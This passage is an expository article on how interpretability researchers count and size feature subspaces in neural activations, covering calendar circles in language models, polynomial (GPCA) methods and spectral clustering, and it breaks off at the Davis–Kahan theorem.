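# Estimating the Number and Dimensions of Subspaces in Neural Activations

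## Subspaces in neural activations and what counting them means

A neural network processes its input in layers, and each layer represents the input as a list of numbers. A language model has one such list for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the text. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks produce their outputs, call this list an activation and treat it as a point in a space of $D$ dimensions, where $D$ is the length of the list, often several thousand. Much of their work assumes that this point is a sum or a selection of simpler parts, called features, which each correspond to a property of the input, such as the text being in French or the current word being a weekday.

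A feature subspace here means the line, plane or higher-dimensional flat space through the origin in which one feature varies. Researchers have usually assumed that each feature has a single direction in activation space, and that the distance an activation extends along that direction measures how strongly the feature is present. The sparse autoencoder (SAE), the field's most common tool for finding features, depends on this assumption. It learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation from a few of them. Counting features then means counting directions, but if some features need a plane or something larger, both the number of subspaces and the dimension of each are unknown.

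### Days and months on a circle

The best-known evidence for features with more than one dimension involves days, months and years. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) grouped similar directions in SAE dictionaries for GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, then rebuilt the activations from one group at a time. In the resulting points, the days of the week lay on a circle in calendar order in both models, and so did the months. The years of the twentieth century did too in GPT-2.

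Some models also use the circle to compute answers about weekdays. The researchers gave models 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B got 31 right and Llama 3 8B got 29. The researchers then moved the activation at the weekday's token to another day's place on the circle, replaced everything outside the circle with its average, and checked whether the answer changed to match. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as swapping in the whole activation from a prompt about the other day. GPT-2 also has the circle but solved only 8 of the 49, so finding a circle in a model doesn't guarantee that the model computes with it.

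Any plane is the span of two lines, so counting features requires a rule for when a plane holds one two-dimensional feature rather than two one-dimensional ones. Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into parts that are statistically independent (latitude and longitude might be an example) or into parts that are never active together (breeds of dog). A circle can't be split in either way. When its horizontal coordinate is at its maximum, the vertical one must be zero, so the two are dependent, and this holds however the axes are rotated. A Gaussian cloud in the same plane can be split, because a suitable rotation makes the coordinates of any Gaussian independent. The same plane can therefore count as one two-dimensional feature or two one-dimensional features, depending on how the points in it are distributed.

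Real data satisfy neither condition exactly, and Engels and colleagues replace the yes-or-no test with two scores that measure how reducible a feature is. The three calendar circles ranked 9th, 15th and 28th out of 1,000 GPT-2 groups. Engels and colleagues could not explain why they found so few other interpretable examples.

Treating such a feature as a set of single directions inflates the count. In *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) looked for units that respond to month names in Mistral 7B. They found 77 in an ordinary SAE and 8 in a dictionary whose units are subspaces.

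### One subspace at a time, or several at once

Two standard models describe how subspaces make up a set of activations. In both, $V_i$ is a matrix whose $d_i$ columns are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the $i$-th subspace, and $z_i$ is a list of $d_i$ coordinates within that subspace.

In the **union of subspaces**, each point lies in one subspace:

$$x = V_i z_i \quad \text{for a single } i.$$

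Vidal, Ma and Sastry (2012), in *Generalized Principal Component Analysis (GPCA)*, state the problem this model poses. Given unlabeled points from $n$ subspaces, the task is to find $n$, the dimension $d_i$ and a basis of each subspace, and which points belong to which subspace. One of their applications is sorting photographs of faces under changing light, with one subspace for each person. The model is natural there because a portrait shows one person.

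In the **sum of subspaces**, several are active together. Dalili and Mahdavi write an activation as

$$h = \sum_{i=1}^{F} V_i z_i + \xi,$$

where $\xi$ is noise and at most $s$ of the $F$ coordinate lists are nonzero for any one activation, with $s$ much smaller than $F$. The number of features $F$ may be far larger than $D$, in which case the subspaces cannot all be perpendicular. The model asks only that they come close: a unit vector from one subspace and a unit vector from another have an inner product of at most some small $\mu$. To guarantee that one can tell which subspaces are active, Dalili and Mahdavi also assume $s < \frac{1}{2}(1 + 1/\mu)$. With $\mu = 0.1$ that allows five at once.

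Suppose one feature lies along the east-west line of a room's floor and another along the north-south line. Under the union model the points form a cross, while under the sum model, where both features can be active at once, they cover the floor. A method that looks for a union will report one plane in the second case, which correctly describes where the points lie but misses that there are two features. The mismatch between subspaces and features grows quickly. With 100 feature planes, two active at a time, the points fill 4,950 four-dimensional subspaces, one for each pair, and none of them is a feature. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) explains that a mixture's weights express uncertainty about which single component produced a point, whereas a sum needs several components to be present in it. Which model real activations follow is an empirical question, but a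 counting method generally has to assume an answer in advance.

### Two meanings of "dimension"

The points of a circle, $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$, do not all lie on one line, so the circle's **linear dimension** is two. Its **intrinsic dimension** is one, because the angle $\theta$ alone specifies each point. The linear dimension is never smaller than the intrinsic dimension and can be much larger. Fel and colleagues found an example in InceptionV1, an older image-recognition network that encodes the orientation of a curve in a picture. Orientation is a single angle $\theta$, but the activations vary with $\theta$, $2\theta$ and $3\theta$, each in its own plane, so one intrinsic coordinate takes up six directions. The three planes carry 59, 18 and 12 percent of the variance, leaving 11 percent outside them.

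The plane that shows the weekday circle best usually comes from the second and third strongest directions of variation, because the strongest is a kind of intensity that sets the circle's radius. Engels and colleagues remark that the whole shape is perhaps better thought of as a cone, which has linear dimension three and intrinsic dimension two. So even in this textbook example, the dimension depends on whether intensity counts as part of the feature.

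Engels and colleagues found that phrases like "very early on Tuesday" shifted the activation slightly towards Monday, which suggested that the weekdays lie on a continuous ring. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this and found evidence against it. In Llama 3.1 8B, clock times rotated a weekday's position by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are roughly 44 to 60 degrees apart, and irrelevant phrases like "very rainy" rotated it about as much. Pushing the activation halfway to the next day changed the hour the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large push out of the weekday plane changed it by one to two hours. Prompts that were ambiguous between two days moved the activation towards the centre and hardly at all around the ring.

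Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states that happen to lie on a circle. Weekdays take only seven values, and a colour or an angle might well behave differently. With seven separate states, the linear dimension is still two, because seven points on a circle span a plane, but the intrinsic dimension is no longer one. If there are no activations between the days on the circle, a nearest-neighbour method will mostly measure the scatter within a single day.

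### Measuring angles and directions in use

**Principal angles** measure how closely two subspaces align, whether they are an estimated subspace and the true one or the subspaces of two features. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between a unit vector in one subspace and a unit vector in the other. Each later angle is defined the same way, using only vectors perpendicular to those already chosen, until there are as many angles as the smaller subspace has dimensions. In practice, the angles are computed from orthonormal bases $X$ and $Y$ for the two subspaces. As *The Role of Principal Angles in Subspace Classification* (2015) explains, the singular values of $X^\top Y$ are the cosines of the angles. The number of zero angles is the dimension of the intersection.

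*Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) gives an example with two planes in three dimensions. One plane has the basis $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0)$, and the other has the basis $(1,0,0)$ and $(0, \tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2})$. The singular values are 1 and ½, so the principal angles are 0° and 60°. The planes share a line and are tilted 60° apart around it. In the sum model, $\mu$ is an upper bound on the cosine of the smallest principal angle, so $\mu = 0.1$ keeps every pair of subspaces at least 84° apart.

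Principal component analysis (PCA) is the basic tool for finding how many directions a cloud of points occupies. It starts from the covariance matrix, a $D \times D$ table of how the coordinates vary together. The matrix's eigenvectors are the perpendicular directions of greatest variation, in order, and each eigenvalue is the variance along its direction. If the points lie exactly in a $d$-dimensional subspace, at most $d$ eigenvalues are nonzero. Any noise makes the rest nonzero too, so the number of nonzero eigenvalues, called the rank, no longer shows the dimension of the subspace.

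The **stable rank** is a softer count. *An Introduction to Matrix Concentration Inequalities* (2015) defines it as the sum of a matrix's squared singular values divided by the largest of them. For a cloud centred on the origin, this equals the sum of the covariance eigenvalues over the largest eigenvalue. It lies between 1 and the rank, and it changes smoothly as the data change. Take points spread evenly around a circle of radius 1, which have variance 0.5 in each of two directions, and add noise of variance 0.001 in all of $D = 100$ directions. The rank is 100. The stable rank is

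$$\frac{2 \times 0.501 + 98 \times 0.001}{0.501} \approx 2.2,$$

which is close to the right answer. It is easy to break, though. Keep the same noise in each direction but raise $D$ to 4,096, and the stable rank climbs to about 10. Or drop the noise and squash the circle until its two variances are 0.9 and 0.1, and the stable rank falls to 1.1 although the points still need a plane.

In matrix theory, "intrinsic dimension" has another meaning. *Stable Rank and Intrinsic Dimension of Real and Complex Matrices* (2024) uses the term for a quantity closely related to the stable rank. For the covariance matrix of the clean circle, this quantity is two, while the circle's geometric intrinsic dimension is one.

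### Why the question needs a rule

Any set of activations fits with zero error into a single subspace, the whole $D$-dimensional space, or into a collection of lines, one through each point. Neither description is informative about the data. A useful description lies between these two extremes, and fit alone is not enough to identify it.

One remedy is to charge for complexity. *An Integer Programming Approach To Subspace Clustering With Missing Data* (2023) uses a cost called the effective dimension, which Huang and colleagues proposed in 2004. It counts the numbers needed to write everything down. An $r$-dimensional subspace of $D$-dimensional space takes $r(D-r)$ numbers to specify, and each point inside it takes $r$ more. Suppose there are 200 points in three dimensions, 100 on each of two lines that cross at the origin:

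| Description | Numbers for the subspaces | Numbers for the points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One three-dimensional space | 0 | 600 | 600 |
| One plane | 2 | 400 | 402 |
| Two lines | 4 | 200 | 204 |
| 200 lines, one per point | 400 | 200 | 600 |

The two empty descriptions need exactly as many numbers as listing the raw data, and the two lines need far fewer. With noise, no point sits exactly on its line, so the comparison also has to include the fitting error, and someone has to decide how much reduction in error justifies one extra number. That choice can determine the result. *Fusion Subspace Clustering for Incomplete Data* (2022) shows the full range of results by penalizing the separation between subspaces. At zero penalty, every point keeps its own subspace, and as the penalty grows, the subspaces merge until only one is left.

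The difficulty remains even when the data are clean. Vidal and colleagues give a set of points that fits two lines and a plane just as well as two planes, one of which contains both lines. They consider the first description correct because two crossing lines do not fill a plane, and because the data should be divided into pieces that cannot be divided further. This rule is sensible, but it does not follow from the fit. The same problem arises with learned dictionaries, where Fel and colleagues found that reconstruction kept improving as they allowed more subspaces or larger ones.

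Five approaches to the problem use different evidence. The polynomial approach finds equations that every data point satisfies. Eigenvalue-gap methods build a graph linking points that appear to share a subspace, then look for a jump in the graph's eigenvalues. *Sparse Subspace Clustering* (Elhamifar and Vidal, 2012), for example, links each point to a few others that combine to reproduce it. Neighbour-distance methods measure how quickly a point gains neighbours as the search radius grows. Methods that learn a dictionary of subspaces measure how well a few groups of directions reconstruct each activation. Shortest-description methods, such as the one in *Segmentation of Multivariate Mixed Data via Lossy Data Coding and Compression* (Ma, Derksen and colleagues, 2006), compare how many bits it takes to encode the data to a fixed accuracy under each candidate grouping.

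## Counting subspaces with polynomial equations

Generalized principal component analysis (GPCA) assumes that the data lie in a union of subspaces. Vidal and colleagues describe finding these subspaces as a chicken-and-egg problem, because PCA could fit a subspace to each group if the points were already sorted, but sorting them would be easy only if the subspaces were known. They avoid this problem by looking for polynomial equations that every data point satisfies, whichever subspace it belongs to. Without noise, and with enough well-spread points, these equations determine the number of subspaces and their dimensions exactly.

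### A plane and a line

Take the plane $z = 0$ and the line $x = y = 0$ in three dimensions. Every point on either of them satisfies

$$xz = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad yz = 0.$$

No other point does, because if $z$ is not zero, then $x$ and $y$ must both be zero. Multiplying the equations of the plane and the line gives polynomial equations for the points that lie on one or the other.

The gradients of these polynomials give the dimensions of the subspaces. A polynomial's gradient is the list of its partial derivatives. At a point where the polynomial is zero, its gradient is either zero or perpendicular to the surface of zeros. Here the gradients are $(z, 0, x)$ and $(0, z, y)$. At the point $(1,1,0)$ on the plane, both equal $(0,0,1)$. They span one direction, so the plane has dimension $3 - 1 = 2$. At $(0,0,1)$ on the line, they are $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0)$, which span two directions, so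 the line has dimension $3 - 2 = 1$. The rank of the gradients at a point is the codimension of the subspace through that point, which is the number of independent directions perpendicular to the subspace.

This needs one point from each subspace. The first can be any data point. If it comes from the plane, dividing both polynomials by $z$ leaves $x$ and $y$, which are both zero only on the line, so the next point must come from the line.

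### Fitting the equations to data

In practice the polynomials are unknown, but finding them is a linear problem. Any degree-2 polynomial of this kind in three variables has the form

$$c_1x^2 + c_2xy + c_3xz + c_4y^2 + c_5yz + c_6z^2,$$

and each data point gives one linear equation in the six coefficients. The six products of variables are called monomials. The **Veronese map** of degree $n$ replaces a point by the list of all its degree-$n$ monomials, of which there are

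$$M_n(D) = \binom{n+D-1}{n}.$$

Stacking these lists gives a matrix with one row per data point. A polynomial is zero on all the data exactly when multiplying the matrix by its coefficients gives zero, so the number of independent polynomials that are zero on the data is $M_n(D)$ minus the rank. For the plane and line, the rank is 4, so there are two such polynomials. A computer might return $xz + yz$ and $xz - yz$ instead of the original pair, but their gradients span the same directions.

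The number of subspaces is easiest to find when they are all hyperplanes, meaning subspaces of dimension $D-1$. Each hyperplane is the zero set of one linear factor, and $n$ of them together are the zero set of the product of their $n$ factors. No polynomial of lower degree can vanish on all of them, so $n$ is the lowest degree at which the matrix loses rank:

$$n = \min\{i : \text{rank} < M_i(D)\}.$$

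In the first GPCA paper (2003), Vidal and colleagues recovered the hyperplanes by factoring this product, which can be done in closed form only for up to four subspaces. The product's gradient gives the hyperplanes' normals without factoring. At a point on only one hyperplane, every term of the gradient except one contains a zero factor, and the remaining term points along that hyperplane's normal.

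The rank test needs at least $M_n(D) - 1$ points. With fewer, some polynomial will equal zero at all of them by chance, so the matrix loses rank whether or not there are any subspaces.

### Smaller subspaces and unequal sizes

The simple count fails for subspaces smaller than hyperplanes. For example, points on the $x$-axis and the $y$-axis all satisfy $z = 0$, so the rank drops at degree 1 and the formula gives one subspace instead of two. If all the subspaces have the same dimension $d$, a random projection to $d+1$ dimensions solves this by turning them into hyperplanes. We can find $d$ by trying projections of different sizes. In $d$ dimensions or fewer, the projected points fill the space and satisfy no polynomial equation, so the smallest projection with a rank drop has $d+1$ dimensions.

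The count can still be wrong when the subspaces have different dimensions. The $x$ and $y$ axes together with the plane $x + y = 0$ form the ambiguous arrangement from the previous section. The matrix has full rank 3 at degree 1 and rank 5 out of 6 at degree 2, so the formula gives two subspaces instead of three. The one polynomial at degree 2 is $z(x+y)$, which is zero on the plane $x + y = 0$ and on the plane $z = 0$, which contains both axes.

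Vidal and colleagues handle this recursively, sorting the points into the two planes and repeating the test inside each. The points in the plane $z = 0$ satisfy $xy = 0$, so they split into two lines. The points in $x + y = 0$ satisfy no further equation, so that plane is not split. The final answer, two lines and one plane, is correct.

This can go wrong where the two planes cross. Tsakiris and Vidal (2015), in *Filtrated Algebraic Subspace Clustering*, point out that if the algorithm assigns data on the crossing line to $z = 0$, it finds a third line there, which they call a ghost subspace, and counts four subspaces instead of three.

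Recursion is unnecessary if an upper bound $m$ on the number of subspaces is known. The gradients of all the degree-$m$ polynomials that vanish on the subspaces then recover each subspace exactly, provided that the subspaces are transversal, meaning that they intersect in as few dimensions as their sizes allow. The bound can be loose, but a looser bound means more monomials. If it is too loose for the amount of data, some polynomials will vanish on the data points but not on the subspaces.

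### What Hilbert functions add

The rank test uses only the first degree at which an equation appears. The **Hilbert function** $h(k)$ gives the number of independent polynomials of degree $k$ that vanish on the subspaces, for every $k$. Yang, Rao and colleagues (2005), in *Hilbert Functions and Applications to the Estimation of Subspace Arrangements*, proposed using it to choose between models. Derksen, in *Hilbert series of subspace arrangements*, then found a formula for $n$ transversal subspaces:

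$$h(k) = \sum_S (-1)^{|S|}\binom{k+D-1-c_S}{D-1-c_S} \quad \text{for } k \ge n.$$

Here $S$ runs over all groups of the subspaces, including the empty group, and $c_S$ is the sum of the codimensions in the group. The formula leaves out groups for which $c_S$ is $D$ or more. The two readings of the ambiguous arrangement have these counts:

| Degree | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two planes | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 |
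| One plane and two lines | 1 | 4 | 8 | 13 |

They agree at degree 2, which is why the rank test can't tell them apart, and they differ at every higher degree.

Derksen also proved that the calculation works in reverse: $D$ consecutive values of the Hilbert function, starting at degree $n$, determine all the codimensions. Take the values 4, 8 and 13 from the second row. Only one combination of the formula's binomials fits them:

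$$h(k) = \binom{k+2}{2} - \binom{k+1}{1} - 2\binom{k}{0}.$$

The coefficients $1, -1, -2$ give the polynomial $1 - t - 2t^2$. Up to the $t^2$ term, this must equal a product with one factor $(1 - t^c)$ for each subspace of codimension $c$. The $-t$ term means there is one subspace of codimension 1. Dividing by $(1-t)$ leaves $1 - 2t^2$ up to the same order, so there are two of codimension 2. The subspaces are therefore one plane and two lines, and the method finds them without assigning any points to subspaces.

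The guarantee depends on transversality. Three planes in general position in four dimensions have 8 vanishing polynomials of degree 3. In Derksen's examples, three planes that all share a line have 10 if together they span the whole space and 11 if they span only three dimensions. The planes have the same dimension in all three cases, so the counts no longer determine the dimensions in the same way. Transversality is a strict condition for neural activations, because two feature planes in a 4,096-dimensional space violate it if they share even one line. A recent paper, *A complex associated to a family of ideals* (2026), relaxes the condition somewhat by showing that the higher-degree terms of the formula can still be correct when transversality holds only in part.

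### Noise removes the exact test

Suppose noise moves a point on the plane from $(1,1,0)$ to $(1,1,0.05)$. Then $xz$ is 0.05 instead of zero. No choice of six coefficients satisfies hundreds of such slightly inconsistent equations. The matrix therefore has full rank at degree 2 and at every other degree for which there are enough points, so the test never determines $n$.

Vidal and colleagues replace the exact test with a threshold on the matrix's singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$, which would include exact zeros if there were no noise. They keep the first $r$ and treat the rest as zero, choosing the $r$ that minimizes

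$$\frac{\sigma_{r+1}^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{r}\sigma_i^2} + \kappa r.$$

The first term is large if the cut discards a substantial singular value, and the second adds $\kappa$ for each one kept. The user has to choose $\kappa$. Derksen suggests estimating the Hilbert function from noisy data by PCA on the monomials, but this also requires deciding which small values count as zero. *Estimation of Subspace Arrangements with Applications in Modeling and Segmenting Mixed Data* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2008) surveys the algebra and statistical methods for noise and outliers. The effective dimension of Huang and colleagues is another selection criterion, based on the total size of the description.

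Tsakiris and Vidal call estimating the number of polynomials under noise "an extremely challenging problem" and report that small errors in the estimate dramatically affect the grouping. In the example of the plane and line, if the threshold accepts a third polynomial that doesn't really vanish, its gradient usually adds a second direction at points on the plane, and the method identifies the plane as a line.

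The fit also becomes less accurate. For hyperplanes, least squares on the coefficients minimizes the product of a point's squared distances to all the hyperplanes, so a point far from the hyperplanes it doesn't belong to gets extra weight. It also ignores that most polynomials don't factor into linear pieces. Vidal and colleagues give this as the reason GPCA deteriorates as the number of subspaces grows.

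### What the experiments found

Vidal and colleagues tested GPCA on two to four random planes in three dimensions, with 200 points per plane and noise of up to 5 percent. They measured the average angle between the true and estimated normals over 1,000 trials. GPCA had about half the error of the older factoring method, but its error rose rapidly with the number of planes. The most accurate results came from using GPCA as the starting point for iterative methods that alternate between assigning points to subspaces and refitting the subspaces. These results do not show how often GPCA would find the right number of planes.

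Results were similar on a simulated motion task, where each moving object corresponds to a plane and the noise was up to one pixel in a 500 × 500 image. With two objects, GPCA classified over 96 percent of the points correctly, and its error in the direction of motion was under 1.3 degrees. With more objects, accuracy fell as low as about 78 percent and the error rose to nearly 8 degrees.

There is some evidence that the threshold can recover the number of subspaces. On three real video sequences with two motions each, it gave the correct number for every $\kappa$ from $2 \times 10^{-7}$ to $20 \times 10^{-7}$, and GPCA then classified every point correctly. A tenfold range makes $\kappa$ fairly easy to set, but only for a user who knows roughly where the range lies. Three sequences with the same number of motions are also a small test.

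Tsakiris and Vidal wanted a method that keeps the algebraic guarantees and tolerates noise. Their method builds what they call a filtration and doesn't need to estimate how many polynomials there are. It picks one data point, finds a single polynomial that vanishes on the data, and uses the gradient at that point to define a hyperplane containing the point's subspace. It then keeps only the data in that hyperplane and repeats these steps inside it. Each step removes one dimension, and when no new polynomial exists, the remaining space is the point's subspace. They prove that this recovers the number of subspaces and every dimension, given perfect data and an upper bound on $n$.

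The noisy version projects points onto each hyperplane and drops those that lie too far away. It runs one filtration per data point, then groups points that survive each other's filtrations. Tsakiris and Vidal compared it with the usual noise-tolerant form of GPCA, which fits one polynomial and groups points whose gradients align. The data came from three random subspaces in nine dimensions, with 200 points each. The table gives the percentage of points in the wrong group:

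| Dimensions | One polynomial, no noise | One polynomial, noise 0.05 | Filtration, no noise | Filtration, noise 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 4 | 42 | 58 | 0 | 1 |
| 4, 5, 6 | 39 | 46 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, 5, 8 | 14 | 36 | 0 | 3 |
| 8, 8, 8 | 0 | 11 | 0 | 14 |

The single polynomial works well only for hyperplanes. A smaller subspace has many perpendicular directions, and the gradient may lie along different ones at different points. Filtrations fix most of this problem, but the noisy version estimates only the dimensions and needs the number of subspaces (here, three) as an input, even though the algebra gives that number exactly when there is no noise.

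The hyperplane row also shows where algebraic methods have an advantage. Sparse Subspace Clustering misplaced 55 percent of those points even without noise, because its guarantees assume subspaces that are small compared with the whole space. Feature subspaces in a language model are small in this sense if they resemble the weekday circle.

### The cost in a language model

The number of monomials grows very quickly with the length of the activation. For $D = 4{,}096$,

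$$M_2 = \frac{4096 \times 4097}{2} = 8{,}390{,}656,$$

$$M_3 = \frac{4096 \times 4097 \times 4098}{6} \approx 11.5 \text{ billion}.$$

Polynomials of degree 2 are enough for only two hyperplanes. Fitting them needs about 8.4 million activations, and the matrix would occupy about 280 terabytes at four bytes per entry. Tsakiris and Vidal estimate the number of operations as the number of points times the square of the number of monomials. This is roughly $6 \times 10^{20}$ operations at degree 2, which a large computing cluster could manage, and $1.5 \times 10^{30}$ at degree 3. Their filtrations require even more computation because each data point needs its own series of polynomials.

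Researchers usually project the data to fewer dimensions first. Vidal and colleagues prove that if the largest subspace has dimension $d_{\max}$, almost every projection to $d_{\max} + 1$ dimensions preserves the number of subspaces and all their dimensions. They used PCA to reduce 1,200-pixel face photographs of three people to three dimensions, and GPCA then sorted the photographs by person without error. Similarly, a hundred planes in 4,096 dimensions become a hundred planes in three dimensions, and a degree-100 polynomial in three variables has only 5,151 monomials.

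But $d_{\max}$ must be known in advance, and for neural activations it isn't. If the guess is too low, the largest subspaces fill the projected space and no equations are left. If it is too high, the computation becomes large again. Even when all the subspaces have the same dimension, Vidal and colleagues note that noise may make it necessary to search up to $D-1$ dimensions and $N/(D-1)$ possible numbers of subspaces, where $N$ is the number of points. For a million activations of length 4,096, that is about a million combinations.

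Projection also brings the subspaces closer together. Random planes in 4,096 dimensions are nearly perpendicular. After projection to three dimensions, each of a hundred random planes would typically have a neighbour about seven degrees away. The theorem still holds because the planes remain distinct, but a little noise is enough to make neighbouring planes hard to tell apart. Vidal and colleagues say it is unclear what a good projection is when the data are noisy. They suggest trying several random projections and keeping the one with the smallest fitting error.

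This assumes that each activation lies in one feature's subspace. If two of the hundred planes are active at a time, GPCA would have to find the subspaces spanned by the 4,950 possible pairs. Even after projection to five dimensions, that requires a polynomial of degree 4,950 with about 25 trillion monomials.

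## Counting subspaces from gaps between eigenvalues

Spectral methods are named after a matrix's spectrum, which is its list of eigenvalues. They compare points in pairs, so noise that causes errors in a few comparisons harms them less than it harms the polynomial test. They build an **affinity graph** with one node for each data point and an edge between any two points that appear to share a subspace. Ideally, no edge joins points from different subspaces, and the edges within each subspace connect all of its points. The graph then has one connected component (a separate piece of the graph) for each subspace.

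### From a graph to a count

Let $w_{ij} \ge 0$ be the weight of the edge between points $i$ and $j$, and let $W$ be the matrix of these weights. A point's degree is the total weight of its edges. If $\Delta$ is the matrix with the degrees on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the graph's **Laplacian** is

$$L = \Delta - W.$$

Its eigenvalues reveal the number of components, for a reason explained by von Luxburg (2007), in *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering*. Give each point a number $f_i$. Then

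$$f^\top L f = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}(f_i - f_j)^2.$$

No term in this sum is negative, so no eigenvalue of $L$ is negative. The sum is zero only if $f$ has the same value at both ends of every edge, which means $f$ is constant on each component. With $n$ components there are $n$ independent ways to choose such an $f$, so exactly $n$ eigenvalues are zero.

For example, suppose a graph has five points, with edges of weight 1 joining the first three to each other and the last two to each other. The eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2, 3 and 3. If a mistaken edge of weight 0.1 is added between the two groups, the eigenvalues become roughly 0, 0.08, 2.05, 3 and 3.07. Only one is exactly zero, because the graph is now in one piece, but two are close to zero, so counting the small eigenvalues still gives the correct number of groups.

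Many methods use the normalized Laplacian, $I - \Delta^{-1/2}W\Delta^{-1/2}$, which keeps points with many heavy edges from dominating. It has the same number of zero eigenvalues as the unnormalized Laplacian, and its other eigenvalues are at most 2.

### Which points to link

The main methods look for linear relations between points to decide which ones share a subspace, because distance alone is a poor guide. For example, $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$ lie on the same line through the origin, but $(1,0)$ is much closer to $(0.9, 0.3)$, which lies on a different line.

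Sparse subspace clustering, the method of Elhamifar and Vidal, writes each point as a combination of the others, using as few of them as possible. A point in a $d$-dimensional subspace needs at most $d$ other points from that subspace, provided they span it, and combinations that draw on other subspaces usually need more. Finding the smallest number of points is computationally hard, so the method minimizes the total size of the coefficients. With the data points as the columns of $X$, it solves

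$$\min_Z \sum_{i,j}|Z_{ij}| \quad \text{subject to} \quad X = XZ,\; Z_{ii} = 0.$$

The last condition prevents a point from representing itself. The edge between points $i$ and $j$ has weight $|Z_{ij}| + |Z_{ji}|$.

Low-rank representation drops that condition and looks for the matrix $Z$ of lowest rank. *Robust Recovery of Subspace Structures by Low-Rank Representation* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2010) applies it to subspace clustering. The rank is also hard to minimize directly, so the method minimizes the sum of the singular values of $Z$. For clean data, the exact solution is $Z = VV^\top$, where $X = U\Sigma V^\top$ is the singular value decomposition without the zero singular values. The researchers scale the rows of $V$ to length 1 and use their squared inner products as edge weights. For noisy data, they add an error term, and the user has to choose how heavily to penalize it.

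Both methods are guaranteed never to join points from different subspaces with an edge if the data are clean and the subspaces are **independent**, meaning that their dimensions add up to the dimension of the space they span together. Low-rank representation also needs enough points to span each subspace. The part of $Z$ for each subspace then has rank equal to that subspace's dimension, so the method recovers the dimensions as well as the number of subspaces.

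Independence requires more than having no direction in common. Three lines in a plane share no direction, but they are not independent, because their dimensions add up to three and the plane has only two. If the data are the six points $\pm(1,0)$, $\pm(0,1)$ and $\pm(1,1)$, two on each line, low-rank representation gives a weight of 1 to edges within a line and 0.25 to edges between lines. The eigenvalues of the normalized Laplacian are then 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1 and 1. Only one is zero, and the two gaps of 0.5 support counts of one and three equally well.

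An activation space with 4,096 dimensions can contain at most 2,048 independent planes, so the guarantee cannot apply if a model represents more features than it has dimensions. The method may still work when the subspaces are not independent. Liu and colleagues tried 11 subspaces of dimension 20 in a 200-dimensional space, which is slightly too small for them to be independent. Edges appeared between subspaces, but the researchers judged them weak enough to still allow an accurate grouping.

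Heckel and Bölcskei (2013), in *Subspace Clustering via Thresholding and Spectral Clustering*, use a method that needs less computation. They scale the points to unit length and link only pairs whose inner products are large in absolute value. Two random unit vectors in the same $d$-dimensional subspace have an inner product of typical size $1/\sqrt{d}$. If they come from different, randomly oriented subspaces of a $D$-dimensional space, the typical size is $1/\sqrt{D}$. For planes in 4,096 dimensions, the typical sizes are 0.71 and 0.016, so it is usually easy to tell whether two points share a plane.

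This method doesn't need independent subspaces, and Heckel and Bölcskei show that it can succeed even when subspaces intersect. *Robust Subspace Clustering via Thresholding* (2013) extends the guarantees to data with Gaussian noise or missing entries, as long as the subspaces are sufficiently distinct and each contains enough points. The method tolerates more noise when the subspaces have lower dimension. The points also need to be well spread within each subspace. If the activations for each weekday form a tight cluster, a graph that keeps only a few links per point could split the weekday plane into seven pieces.

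Building the graph takes $N^2$ inner products for $N$ points. For a million activations of length 4,096, that is about $4 \times 10^{15}$ multiplications, far fewer than the polynomial approach requires. This count does not grow with the number of subspaces.

### Counting eigenvalues that are almost zero

With real data, someone has to decide which eigenvalues are small enough to count. Let $\lambda_1 \le \lambda_2 \le \dots \le \lambda_N$ be the eigenvalues of the normalized Laplacian. The **eigengap rule** cuts the list at its largest jump:

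$$\hat{n} = \arg\max_{1 \le i < N}\,(\lambda_{i+1} - \lambda_i).$$

Liu and colleagues use a soft threshold instead. They choose a cutoff $\tau$ between 0 and 1 and compute

$$\hat{n} = N - \text{int}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_\tau(\lambda_i)\right), \qquad f_\tau(\lambda) = \begin{cases} 1 & \lambda \ge \tau \\ \log_2(1 + \lambda^2/\tau^2) & \lambda < \tau, \end{cases}$$

where int rounds to the nearest whole number. An eigenvalue of zero adds one to the count, an eigenvalue at or above $\tau$ adds nothing, and those in between add a fraction. At half the cutoff, for instance, an eigenvalue adds 0.68.

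Two made-up lists of eight eigenvalues illustrate the rules:

- **Clear gap:** 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.61, 0.74, 0.83, 0.90, 0.96
- **No clear gap:** 0, 0.05, 0.11, 0.20, 0.31, 0.44, 0.58, 0.70

| Illustration | Largest gap | Eigengap count | Soft count, τ = 0.06 | Soft count, τ = 0.08 | Soft count, τ = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear gap | 0.59 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| No clear gap | 0.14 | 6 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

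In the first list, both rules give three subspaces for every cutoff. In the second, the soft count depends on the cutoff, and the eigengap rule gives six only because a gap of 0.14 is slightly larger than one of 0.13. Lowering the seventh eigenvalue from 0.58 to 0.56 would change the eigengap count to seven.

### What a large gap guarantees

Suppose noise changes the Laplacian from $L$ to $L + E$, and let $\|E\|$ be the largest singular value of $E$. By Weyl's inequality, no eigenvalue can move by more than $\|E\|$. If $\|E\| = 0.05$, each gap can change by at most 0.1. In the first list, the gap of 0.59 stays at 0.49 or more and the next largest, 0.13, grows to at most 0.23, so the count remains three. In the second list, the largest gap could shrink to 0.04, and several others could become larger than it.

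The **Davis–Kahan theorem** gives a similar guarantee for the eigenvectors. These matter because spectral methods use the first $n$ eigenvectors to sort the points into groups. In one convenient form, the theorem is

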